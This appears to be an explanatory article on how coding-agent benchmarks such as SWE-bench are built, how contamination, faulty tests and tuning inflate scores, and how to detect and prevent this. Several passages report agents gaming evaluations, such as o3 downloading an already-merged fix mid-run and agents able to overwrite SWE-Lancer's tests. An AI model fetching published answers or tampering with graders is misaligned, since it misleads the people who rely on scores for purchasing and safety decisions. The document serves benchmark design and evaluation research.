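# Benchmarks for AI coding agents that resist gaming and contamination

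## How coding-agent benchmarks work and how their scores can mislead

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by using tools to read, edit and run code in a loop. A benchmark for coding agents is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic way of grading each attempt. The main result is the pass rate, the share of tasks the agent solves. The best-known of these benchmarks are SWE-bench (SWE stands for "software engineering") and its successors, which take their tasks from the history of real software projects. Developers quote pass rates when they release a model, and a high one ought to mean that the agent can do a programmer's work. It may also mean that the answers were in the model's training data, that the agent looked them up, that the grader passed incorrect solutions, or that somebody tuned the run to suit the benchmark.

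A benchmark score measures a model together with its effort setting and its harness, the ordinary software that gives the model tools and instructions and runs the loop. The harness can greatly affect the score. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4 solved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite, an easier 300-task subset of SWE-bench, with an early harness and 28.3% with a later one.

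### One task from bug report to grade

Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites, checks each new username against a pattern that allows letters, digits and a few symbols. The pattern used to end with a dollar sign, which marks the end of the text. Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that in Python the dollar sign also matches just before a final newline, so the pattern would accept a username that ended with one. Grosse suggested replacing the markers at both ends of the pattern with the stricter `\A` and `\Z`. A contributor wrote the change, and a reviewer pointed out that its tests did not cover a newline at the start of a name. The contributor confirmed that the old starting marker, a caret, already handled that case, then restored it and kept only the `\Z`. The final fix changes one marker on each of two lines.

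That exchange became the SWE-bench task django-11099. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) made every task from a pull request, which is a proposed code change that a project's maintainers review and merge. The repository snapshot is the project's code just before the fix. The task description is the text of the bug report, the only account of the job the agent gets. The reference patch is the human fix without its tests. Those tests become the hidden tests, which the agent can't see. Some are fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass after the fix, so they check that the fault is gone. Others are pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after the fix. These are regression tests, which catch an agent that repairs one thing and breaks another. Jimenez and colleagues sorted the tests by running them with and without the reference patch, and discarded any candidate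 task that had no fail-to-pass test.

The agent works in a container, an isolated software environment with the right version of Python and the libraries the project needs. Johnson and Helm's *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) describes what two systems did on django-11099, based on the systems' trajectories, the recorded sequences of actions and observations. Both systems found the right file and changed the two patterns to the form Grosse had suggested. One wrote two test scripts that failed because Django's settings were missing, then a third that tried the new pattern by itself, and submitted its change without running Django's own tests. The other compared the old and new patterns on names with and without a newline, then ran the project's authentication tests, all 494 of which passed. The grade does not reflect this difference in care.

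Grading is the job of the verifier, a program that applies the agent's change, runs the hidden tests and reports the result. In the original SWE-bench procedure it

1. resets the repository to the snapshot and installs the project,
2. adds the hidden tests,
3. applies the agent's patch, giving a zero if the patch cannot be made to fit,
4. runs the test files and reads the outcome of each listed test from the log.

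The task counts as solved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. A test missing from the log counts as a failure, and there is no partial credit. The verifier never compares the agent's code with the reference patch. Both systems wrote `\A` where Django kept the caret, but the two markers behave alike in this pattern, so a fair test gives the same result for either.

The model SWE-Llama deserved to fail one task from Sphinx, a documentation generator. One section of Sphinx's output had the wrong format when a certain setting was on. SWE-Llama edited the correct function but made it behave as though the setting were always on, so the edit failed a hidden test that ran with the setting off.

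### Short puzzles and whole repositories

Earlier coding benchmarks used problems more like job interview questions. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, trace these benchmarks back to HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten problems, followed by MBPP, with about 1,000 Python problems for beginners, and APPS, with 10,000 that range from simple to hard. Each problem contains everything the solver needs and usually takes only a few lines of code to solve. Grading is also simple, because the problem specifies the name and purpose of the function that the tests call.

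In SWE-bench, the average repository has 3,010 files and 438,000 lines of code, not counting tests, while the average task description is 195 words long. The average reference patch edits about 33 lines. Most of the difficulty lies in finding those lines and leaving the rest of the project intact, which is closer to programmers' daily work than solving an interview puzzle is. This realism has drawbacks because the material was not written as an exam. A maintainer writes tests to check one particular fix, often after a long discussion that the agent never sees. The fix itself is also public, already merged into a popular open-source project. Interview puzzles can leak too, but their solutions are seldom published this way.

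### From SWE-bench to SWE-Bench Pro V2

Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench in October 2023, with 2,294 tasks filtered from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 Python repositories. The best model they tested, Claude 2, solved 1.96%. The model was hardly an agent in today's sense, because a text-search program chose some files and the model had to write its patch from those without running anything. By August 2024, the top agents had reached 20%.

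That month OpenAI and the SWE-bench team published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks chosen after 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. With its best harness, GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, against 16% on the original. Part of the gain came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if many of the discarded tasks had been impossible. Eighteen months later the top score had nearly stopped rising, going from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that an audit had found both flawed tests and memorised solutions.

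Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI training and evaluation, had released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, and 731 of the tasks are public. The changes are larger, with the average reference solution covering 107 lines in four files. GPT-5 had the best score in the launch announcement, 23.3%, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. Eight months later the top score was 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. In that publication, from July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after a second audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

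*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), released in October 2026, repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 public tasks, leaving 642. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's harness Claude Code, solved all but four of these (99.4%).

| Benchmark | Released | Tasks | Score at release | Later top score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | 2,294 | 1.96% | 20% (August 2024) | Verified replaced it |
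| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 500 | 33.2% (GPT-4o) | 80.9% (February 2026) | OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public set | September 2025 | 731 | 23.3% | 80.3% (eight months later) | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | October 2026 | 642 | 99.4% | | Near its ceiling at release |

V2 was thus close to saturation on the day it came out. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. V2 still separates weaker systems, which score as low as 87.2% on the full set and 52.9% on 51 selected hard tasks. But the rise from 80.3% to 99.4% doesn't measure progress, because the tasks changed along with the agents. Of the 27 tasks whose instructions the engineers corrected, every system tried on the old wording had failed 18, and all the frontier systems now solve 15.

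### How a score parts from ability

Contamination occurs when a model is exposed to a benchmark's tasks or solutions during training. The corrected username pattern is in Django's published code, including the copy of *validators.py* that the Linux distribution Debian keeps online, so a model trained on public code has very probably seen it. When OpenAI's testers gave Gemini 3 Flash little more than the task's identifier, it reproduced the fix, including the caret that Grosse had proposed to replace. A contaminated model may be able to fix the bug without having seen the solution, but its pass on that task is no longer evidence that it can.

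Grading is faulty when the verifier's result disagrees with the actual quality of the work, either by failing good work or by passing bad work. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes another Django task, in which Gemini had to pass certain options on to a restarted program. Gemini wrote each option and its value as separate items in a list, which Python accepts. The hidden test required an exact list in which each pair formed a single item, so a working fix failed. Dan and colleagues found the opposite problem in a task that called for a new cache, a store for recently used data. The tests covered only the error cases, so a cache that saved and returned nothing would have passed. This is called an unearned pass, meaning that the verifier accepts a run in which the agent did not do the intended work, whether or not it cheated.

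Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task, for instance by fetching the published fix or interfering with the verifier. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long tasks, reports such behaviour in 13.8% of runs, including attempts that gained nothing. The effect can resemble contamination, since either way the agent ends up with somebody else's answer. But reward hacking happens during the run, so a designer can block the route and an auditor can look for it in the trajectory, which contains no record of what the model absorbed in training.

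Tuning is adjusting a model, a harness or the run settings to suit one benchmark, and selective reporting is publishing the most flattering of several defensible figures. Neither requires a false statement. Deng and colleagues measured Claude Sonnet 4 at 17.6% on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, with a limit of 50 turns and $2. The leaderboard on Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* page gives it 42.7% on the same tasks with the same harness, but with 250 turns and no cost limit. GPT-5's 23.3% also came from a run under the tighter limits, so the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% may reflect looser limits as well as better models.

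Scores can also mislead when developers leave out some of the tasks. The research group Epoch AI notes in *SWE-bench Verified* that the published score for GPT-5 covered 477 of the 500 tasks and the one for Claude Sonnet 3.7 covered 489, a common practice when some tasks don't run reliably on a developer's machines. At worst, a system that scored 75% on 477 tasks would have failed the other 23, which would lower its score on the full set to about 71.6%. The real effect is probably much smaller. Epoch AI itself leaves out 16 tasks, and calculates that doing so would move GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

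Competition makes these problems worse through Goodhart's law, the observation, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A pass rate may track ability quite well until developers try to raise it for its own sake. When a product launch depends on it, any method of raising it becomes attractive, and some methods are easier than making the model better at programming. This can happen without bad intentions, because a developer who keeps whichever version of a model passes more tests will also keep any tricks that helped it pass.

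Many of the unfair tests were written before anyone competed on them, so Goodhart's law does not explain every fault. But these faults matter more as scores rise. When the best model solved 2% of the tasks, a few hundred impossible ones hardly affected the ranking. Near the maximum score, as Dan and colleagues observe, faulty tasks cause a growing share of the remaining failures.

### Who relies on the scores

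Software teams use SWE-Bench Pro scores to choose models and harnesses. The most common risk for buyers is paying for a difference that does not exist. The top two systems on V2 score 99.4% and 99.1%, a gap of two tasks.

AI laboratories use these scores in safety decisions. In 2024 OpenAI made SWE-bench one of several tests for its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, because an agent that can carry out software projects by itself might pose risks that a chatbot does not. In safety decisions, a score that is too low can do more harm than one that is too high. GPT-4o scored about half as high on SWE-bench before the screening that produced Verified as it did afterwards, and a laboratory that trusted the lower score could have released a model with too few precautions.

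Forecasters and policy researchers care most about how fast scores rise. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, moved its public dashboard from Verified to Pro to track how capabilities grow, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The two benchmarks would have supported very different forecasts. Scores on Verified rose by 6 points in the six months to February 2026, which looks like slowing progress, while scores on Pro rose by 57 points over a largely overlapping eight-month period.

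## Deciding what the score should mean

Whether an agent has cheated on a benchmark depends on what the benchmark is for. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers implemented it. Their definition leaves out the agent's motives. NIST's companion page, *Background*, explains that a measurement fails when the agent departs from the evaluator's intent, whether or not the agent understood that intent. If the evaluator never decided what the benchmark should measure, nobody can tell which passes are unearned.

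A designer starts by writing down the claim a score should support. For a benchmark like SWE-bench, it might read: "Given a bug report and a snapshot of a maintained Python project, this system can write a patch that fixes the bug and breaks nothing else, when nobody has fixed the bug before." Each phrase settles a design question. "This system" means the score measures the harness as well as the model, and "when nobody has fixed the bug before" means that looking up the fix is cheating. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that the designer should state which decision the score will inform.

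Bolder claims need more evidence, as *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) points out. "Solves 70% of these 500 tasks" requires only correct grading, while "can do a programmer's job" also requires proof that the tasks resemble the job. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, and according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of them had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition. A benchmark's label is a poor substitute for a clear definition. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found cases in which scores were more closely related among benchmarks with the same format than among those on the same subject.

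### Open web or sealed environment

While repairing a function for SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's model o3 wrote that it would consult the project's GitHub page, then downloaded the current version of the function, which the maintainers had already fixed. CAISI counts this as cheating because an agent facing a new bug could not look up somebody else's solution. But the same actions, patch and test results would fully earn a pass if the score were meant to show that a system can keep a company's old copy of a library working. A good programmer with that job would check whether the maintainers had already fixed the bug and copy their change.

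Scores for the two claims can be quite different. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports tests by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting scored 87.1% on SWE-Bench Pro when it could access the web and the project's later history, and 73.0% when access to both was restricted. The higher score is closer to how often the system can obtain a working patch by any means. The lower one is closer to how often it can devise a patch itself, which is what a buyer needs to know if all their bugs are new.

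There is still a case for leaving the web open. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin of Poolside, a company that trains coding models, argue that searching for context is a vital skill and that a sealed test differs from how people use agents. In one example, an agent with a graphics task found a small published program for a similar problem and drew on it without copying it. Relating a new problem to a solved one is ordinary engineering, and they decline to call it cheating.

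The case for blocking internet access is stronger for tasks taken from public history, since every task has a published answer. Blocking access also takes little away from agents. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that agents used the internet mostly to install software packages, which a designer can often supply in advance. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline. Designers have a freer choice with tasks from private code, because the fixes aren't online.

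Designers need to publish whichever setting they choose. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It found no clear preferred setting in the benchmark's documentation and discovered the difference by reading the other evaluators' transcripts.

### Puzzles, patches and projects

An interview-style puzzle is self-contained, so a failure is fairly specific evidence about the model's ability to turn a specification into code. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept puzzles as a correct test of the model itself. But puzzles can't show whether an agent can find its way around a large project and change it without damaging it.

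Repository tasks sample only part of software engineering. SWE-bench favours bugs with a clear report and a cleanly merged fix. Developers also ask agents to design an interface, upgrade a dependency or choose between architectures, as Gorinova and colleagues note, and these tasks have several good answers. Tests written for one answer may reject the others. SWE-bench scores are therefore better evidence of how well an agent fixes well-reported bugs than of how well it does software engineering in general.

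The length of the work also matters, because a small difference in accuracy on single patches can become a large one over many changes. Suppose a project takes 50 changes in a row and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each change right 98% of the time will finish 36% of such projects (0.98^50), while one that gets each change right 99% of the time will finish 61%. This calculation is too pessimistic because real agents can notice and repair their mistakes, but a benchmark of single patches hardly measures that ability.

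Long projects are expensive, however, and each one yields little information. A run can take hours and end in a single pass or fail. *SWE-Marathon* has 20 tasks, so each one moves the pass rate by 5 points, compared with 0.16 points in SWE-Bench Pro V2. A failure also doesn't show which part of the system caused it. Gorinova and colleagues recommend testing the parts separately as well, just as programmers test both single functions and whole programs.

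### Model or system

Gorinova and colleagues argue that a score should be credited to the whole system, rather than to the model alone as it usually is, because the harness and the environment can change it as much as a new generation of the model would. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 58.0% and 79.8% depending on the harness. However, Dan and colleagues found that scores for three other models on V2 varied by only 0.9 to 7.5 points across harnesses.

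An evaluator who wants to compare models can run them all in one harness, as CAIS does for its dashboard with a harness that offers only a command line. The harness still affects the scores, because a model trained with other tools may do worse in it. The results can show that model A beats model B in that harness, which is enough for following a trend. A company choosing a product needs scores for the systems on sale, each in its own harness. In either case, Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to require the exact versions of the model, harness, environment and tasks, plus at least one comparison that changes something other than the model.

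### Task validity and outcome validity

Once the claim is fixed, two kinds of validity connect it to the score. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) made these the core of their Agentic Benchmark Checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the verifier reports success if and only if the agent has solved the task.

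Some tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, don't require the ability they are meant to test. Some of its airline customers make requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if the booking database stays as it was. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent running on GPT-4o passes 35%. The verifier checks the database correctly, but an agent can pass these tasks without knowing the ticket rules.

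KernelBench's grading doesn't fully test its task, which is to write fast programs for graphics chips. It checks programs on random inputs that vary in their numbers but not in their shape or memory layout, so programs that would fail on other layouts pass. This overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. Benchmarks can also understate an agent's ability. In OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, 13 of 46 browser tasks broke when websites changed, which lowered one agent's score on that part of the benchmark by 28 points.

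Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in their reporting, the checklist's third part. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, left its tests where an agent could overwrite them and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. The ten benchmarks are not a random sample, and an exploitable flaw may never have affected a published score. Still, all ten were either used by leading developers or had won academic awards.

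The checklist is also useful during construction. It helped CVE-Bench's developers remove an overestimate of 33 percentage points from their test of attacks on web software. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) includes a self-assessment against the checklist and names the lack of a human baseline as the main gap. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since compiled a second checklist from eight recurring flaws that agents exploit, and argues that designers must make benchmarks secure from the start.

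Dan and colleagues give a stricter criterion for a single coding task: every solution that satisfies the instruction must pass, and every other solution must fail. The Django test that demanded one particular list format broke this rule by rejecting valid solutions, and the test that would have accepted a cache that stored nothing broke it by allowing an invalid one. Nobody can verify the criterion completely, because a task has endlessly many possible solutions. Dan and colleagues checked that the reference patch passed and an empty patch failed on all 642 tasks. Where they had corrected an instruction after an audit, a second engineer also had to solve the task from the new text alone.

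Even a perfect verifier of this kind could not detect a copied fix, because a copy satisfies the instruction as well as an original fix does. It would also ignore any quality that the instruction omits, which is one reason maintainers would reject many patches that pass.

### A formal limit on proxy scores

A pass rate is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real value of an agent's work. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when somebody can improve a proxy without any risk of making the real thing worse. In their terms, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and *J*(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

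*J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π) < *J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π′) and *J*<sub>true</sub>(π) > *J*<sub>true</sub>(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. A tie under either reward does not count. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable.

Take one bug and some invented numbers:

| Policy | Hidden tests (proxy) | Real value |
|---|---|---|
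| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Handle only the inputs in the tests | 1 | 0.1 |
| Fix the bug | 1 | 1 |
| Fix the bug half the time, otherwise do nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With only the first three policies, the proxy is unhackable. It gives the narrow patch and the real fix the same score, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. Adding the unreliable but honest agent in the last row makes the proxy hackable, because the narrow patch scores higher than that agent on the tests (1 to 0.5) but has less real value (0.1 to 0.5).

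Skalse and colleagues proved that random mixtures cause this problem in all but two cases. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), a proxy and a true reward can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy identically. Their abstract mentions only the constant case, which is uninteresting because a benchmark on which every possible agent scores 100% avoids misranking agents only by not ranking them at all.

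The proof is short for policies that can make a random choice at the start and stick to it. If neither reward is constant and the two never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, then some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. Mixing these two policies in different proportions gives every value in between. Any other policy therefore ties with one mixture on the proxy and with one on the true reward. If these mixtures differed, a mixture halfway between them would beat the policy on one measure and lose to it on the other, which contradicts the assumption. So for each policy the two mixtures are the same, and the two rankings are identical. Skalse and colleagues use a different argument for policies that respond only to the current situation.

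Any practical set of hidden tests will rank some possible agent above another whose work is more valuable. This is true even among agents with high scores, or among agents that behave almost predictably.

The theorem does not show that any two real systems are in the wrong order, or that the error would be large. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls their standard "clearly too restrictive", and a single reversal of any size is enough to fail it. The result is also much milder for a finite set of policies. There is then always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor identical in its ranking to the true reward, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identified.

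A leaderboard of twelve finished systems is a finite set, so a fair ranking of them is possible in principle, though the theorem doesn't show how to find tests that would produce it. Having a finite number of tasks doesn't provide the same guarantee, because developers can adjust an agent in endless small steps, each of which creates a new policy. The limit therefore matters most when people train or tune against the score. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing gaming requires restricting the available policies or the optimisation. A benchmark can restrict the policies by sealing off the published fixes, and the optimisation by hiding the tests and replacing old tasks.

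### What a robust benchmark needs

Each property below comes with an observation that would show it to be missing.

1. The designers state the claim and the conditions of the run. It is missing if two evaluators can follow the documentation and still run different tests, for example with and without internet access.
2. The tasks represent the work in the claim. A ranking that changes on a fresh sample of that work is evidence against this.
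3. The model has not seen the answers in training. If it can reproduce a reference patch from little more than the task's name, it has.
4. The task description is sufficient. A competent engineer who works from it alone and writes a correct solution should not fail the hidden tests.
5. The tests reject wrong solutions. An empty, trivial or deliberately broken patch that passes is proof of a gap.
6. The agent cannot reach the answers during the run, unless the claim allows it. Look for trajectories that contain the published fix, or a score that drops when the environment is sealed.
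7. The agent cannot influence the grader. If a patch passes in the agent's own container and fails in a clean one, something outside the patch affected the grade.
8. Somebody checks how the passing runs succeeded. This is missing if the publisher reports a pass rate but has not examined any trajectories.
9. Each score names the full system and its uncertainty. A ranking that reverses when the same systems run again was not a reliable ranking.
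10. Higher scores go with better results in real work. The warning sign is a rising pass rate while maintainers accept no more of the agents' patches than before.
11. The benchmark still has room to separate systems, and its owners repair it. When most of the remaining failures come from faulty tasks, it needs repair or retirement.

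## Testing whether models have already seen the answers

Developers rarely publish the training data of their strongest models, so outsiders usually have to infer contamination from how a model behaves. The available methods detect different kinds of exposure, and all of them are better at confirming contamination than at ruling it out.

### How answers reach the training data

The most direct test is to look for a benchmark's code in training data. Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, searched The Stack, a public collection of source code made for training models, and found between 83% and 92% of the repositories behind SWE-bench Lite, depending on the version. The collection may still lack a particular fix if its copy of the project is older than the fix. But Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified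 Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, cite an estimate that 94% of SWE-bench's issues predate the training cutoffs of common models, the dates at which their training data ends.

Bug reports and their discussion threads are also training material. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) compared 83 software benchmarks with the training data of StarCoder, an open model whose data includes GitHub issues. According to Prathifkumar and colleagues, it found 8.7% of SWE-bench and 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified in that data. These are minimum figures, because people checked only the matches that an automatic search had flagged.

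Benchmarks can leak through release notes, which list a project's new features, and through copies of their own files, which web crawls can pick up. OpenAI advises owners to protect published datasets with a password, and developers to filter out files that carry a canary string, a unique marker that identifies test material. Filtering by matching known text is less dependable. The Stack had been filtered this way for HumanEval and MBPP, but Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, still found that it contained solutions to 18.9% of HumanEval's problems and 20.8% of MBPP's.

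A model can benefit from having seen related material in training even if it can't recite the patch. In the task django-14725, the hidden tests use a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning on the task included the fact that Django added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. This is in Django's release notes, so training on the notes alone could make a nearly impossible task one of ordinary difficulty.

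Familiar names also help agents. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the same Django bug twice, once in the original code and once with the project's files, classes and functions renamed. The agent submitted the same patch both times, but it took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones. The limit was 250 actions, so on a harder bug the agent might have finished only with the familiar names.

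Whether this kind of familiarity is a fault depends on what the score is used to predict. A programmer who knows Django well is also faster at fixing it, so a score meant to predict work on popular libraries should reflect that familiarity. But for a buyer whose code is private, the familiarity inflates the score.

### Scores before and after the cutoff

A model cannot have memorised a problem that did not exist when its training data ended. An evaluator can therefore date every problem and compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff. In 2023, Huang and colleagues split problems from the contest site Codeforces by date. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, *LiveCodeBench*, around the idea. It began with 511 problems released between May 2023 and May 2024, nearly all from LeetCode and AtCoder. Every problem has a release date, so an evaluator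 can score a model on any window of time, and new contests keep supplying problems. If a developer has not published a cutoff, the model's release date is used instead.

DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none of those from September, when the DeepSeek models came out. GPT-4o did worse on problems released from its stated cutoff of November 2023 onward. Codestral went from 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 to 28.3% on later ones. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and the Claude 3 models had no comparable drop, and every model's scores stayed fairly level on AtCoder. These contrasts are better evidence of contamination than the size of any one drop, because if LeetCode had simply become harder that autumn, all the models should have done worse at the same time.

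Windows of this kind become outdated. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, used the sixth version of LiveCodeBench, which has 1,055 problems and ends in April 2025. None of those problems is new to a model with a later cutoff.

Comparisons across repository benchmarks are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini in the same harness on SWE-bench Verified, where it solved 46.8% of the tasks, and on 110 tasks created after the model's release, where it solved 17.3%. The 29.5-point gap should not all be attributed to contamination, because people had screened Verified for unfair tasks, while the newer tasks came from SWE-rebench, an automated pipeline that draws on other projects.

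An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. An agent attempts 400 tasks from before its cutoff and solves 240 (60%), then attempts 100 from after it and solves 45 (45%). The gap is 15 points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary with a different draw of tasks, is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 400 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.055, or 5.5 points.

The 95% confidence interval is 15 ± 1.96 × 5.5, or roughly 4 to 26 points. Zero lies outside it, so an unlucky draw of tasks is an unlikely explanation. (The 100 new tasks account for about four-fifths of the variance, so adding more old tasks would hardly narrow the interval.) Now suppose somebody sorts the same tasks by difficulty:

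| Invented results | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks solved | 210 of 280 (75%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Hard tasks solved | 30 of 120 (25%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| All tasks solved | 240 of 400 (60%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |

The agent does equally well on old and new tasks of the same difficulty. It scores higher on the old tasks overall only because 70% of them are easy, compared with 40% of the new ones. There is no sign of memorisation, even though the totals and the confidence interval are the same as before.

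Evaluators can guard against this by comparing tasks of equal difficulty, as long as the difficulty ratings don't come from the pass rates of models that may be contaminated. Contest sites publish ratings, but bug reports rarely have them. Evaluators can also run a second model whose training cutoff is earlier than all 500 tasks. If its score falls by a similar amount on the new tasks, they are probably harder, but if its score holds steady, contamination of the first model is more likely.

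### Searching the training data

When the training data is public, an evaluator can search it for the answers. Riddell and colleagues took each reference solution in HumanEval and MBPP and slid a window of the same length through two public collections, the Python files in The Stack and the code in The Pile. They scored each passage by edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Then they ran the 500 closest passages for each problem through Dolos, a plagiarism detector for student programs that compares structure and ignores names and layout. They used the higher of the two scores, on a scale up to 100.

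Each measure found copies that the other missed. One MBPP solution appeared in The Stack as a comment, which is text that the computer skips, and it scored 91 for wording and 0 for structure. Another solution, which checks a list for duplicates, had the same structure as a function about graphs but different names, and that pair scored 79 for wording and 93 for structure.

The largest StarCoderBase model solved 72% of the MBPP problems in the tenth that most closely matched its training data and 22% in the tenth that matched least. Across three model families and both benchmarks, the gap between these groups ranged from 32 to 62.5 percentage points. Removing every MBPP problem with a match score above 80 lowered StarCoderBase's score from 41.6% to 29.7% and reduced its lead over Pythia, a model trained on The Pile, from 23.8 points to 13.9. The comparison with Pythia is rough because the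 two models had different training data, so different problems were removed for each.

Difficulty could also produce this pattern, since easy problems have short, standard solutions that appear in many places. Riddell and colleagues checked this by comparing models trained on different collections. StarCoderBase did better on the MBPP problems whose solutions were in The Stack than on the rest, but models trained on The Pile generally did worse on them, so those problems were not easier in general. The check is less useful for HumanEval, because many of the same solutions were in both collections.

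The method needs access to the training data, which rules out most leading models. It also needs a lot of computing power. Riddell and colleagues estimated that running the structural comparison on all of The Stack's Python files for MBPP would take 520,000 processor-hours, so they used edit distance to narrow down what they compared. They studied only single functions and models of at most 16 billion parameters, so the gaps they found may differ in size for large agents working in whole repositories.

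If the data is secret but the model can be downloaded, an evaluator can measure how predictable the model finds a solution. For a text of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), the average negative log-likelihood is

NLL = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*t*<sub>i</sub> | *t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t*<sub>i−1</sub>),

where *p* is the probability the model gives to each token after the ones before it. A low value means that the text is familiar. Ramos and colleagues measured 0.15 for an older model, codegen-multi, on the fixed files of Defects4J, a well-known collection of Java bugs. That corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% per token. On new Java repositories the value was 5.6 times as high, which corresponds to about 43%. The new repositories may also be written in a less conventional style, so not all of the difference is memory. Llama 3.1 had much smaller differences between benchmarks. Most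 closed models don't reveal the probabilities that this test needs.

### Asking for what the task leaves out

Evaluators can still test a closed model for contamination by asking it questions. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models a repository's name and the text of a bug report, with no code or file list, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Because some reports mention the file, they also calculated scores using only reports without file paths or import statements. On those, o3 scored 70% for Verified, 63% for other SWE-bench tasks, 50% for newer issues in the same repositories and 47% for popular repositories outside SWE-bench.

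The fall from 63% to 50% occurs within the same projects, which suggests that models remember particular tasks, not just the projects. But projects also move their files, so a model's knowledge of where files are may be out of date for newer issues.

Prathifkumar and colleagues found a much wider gap when they asked models to name every file that the fix had edited. From the bug report alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named them all for 65% of Verified tasks, 12% of tasks from the BeetleBox dataset, and 17% of SWE-rebench tasks from January 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results were similar. Anybody who knows how Django arranges its code could guess that a fault in the username validator is in *validators.py*, so the researchers go too far when they say the test should be logically impossible to pass.

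Their other figures weaken the case that the model memorised fixes. When naming one correct file was enough, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 73% on Verified and 43% on BeetleBox, so the sixfold difference shrinks to less than twofold, probably because BeetleBox fixes more often involve several files. When the model also had a list of the repository's files, it named at least one correct file in 87% of the January 2025 tasks and 84% of Verified tasks. Without the list, it did so in only 35% of the January 2025 tasks. This suggests that it mostly lacked knowledge of how the newer projects were laid out, so familiarity with SWE-bench's repositories could explain its better results on Verified at least as well as memory of individual fixes.

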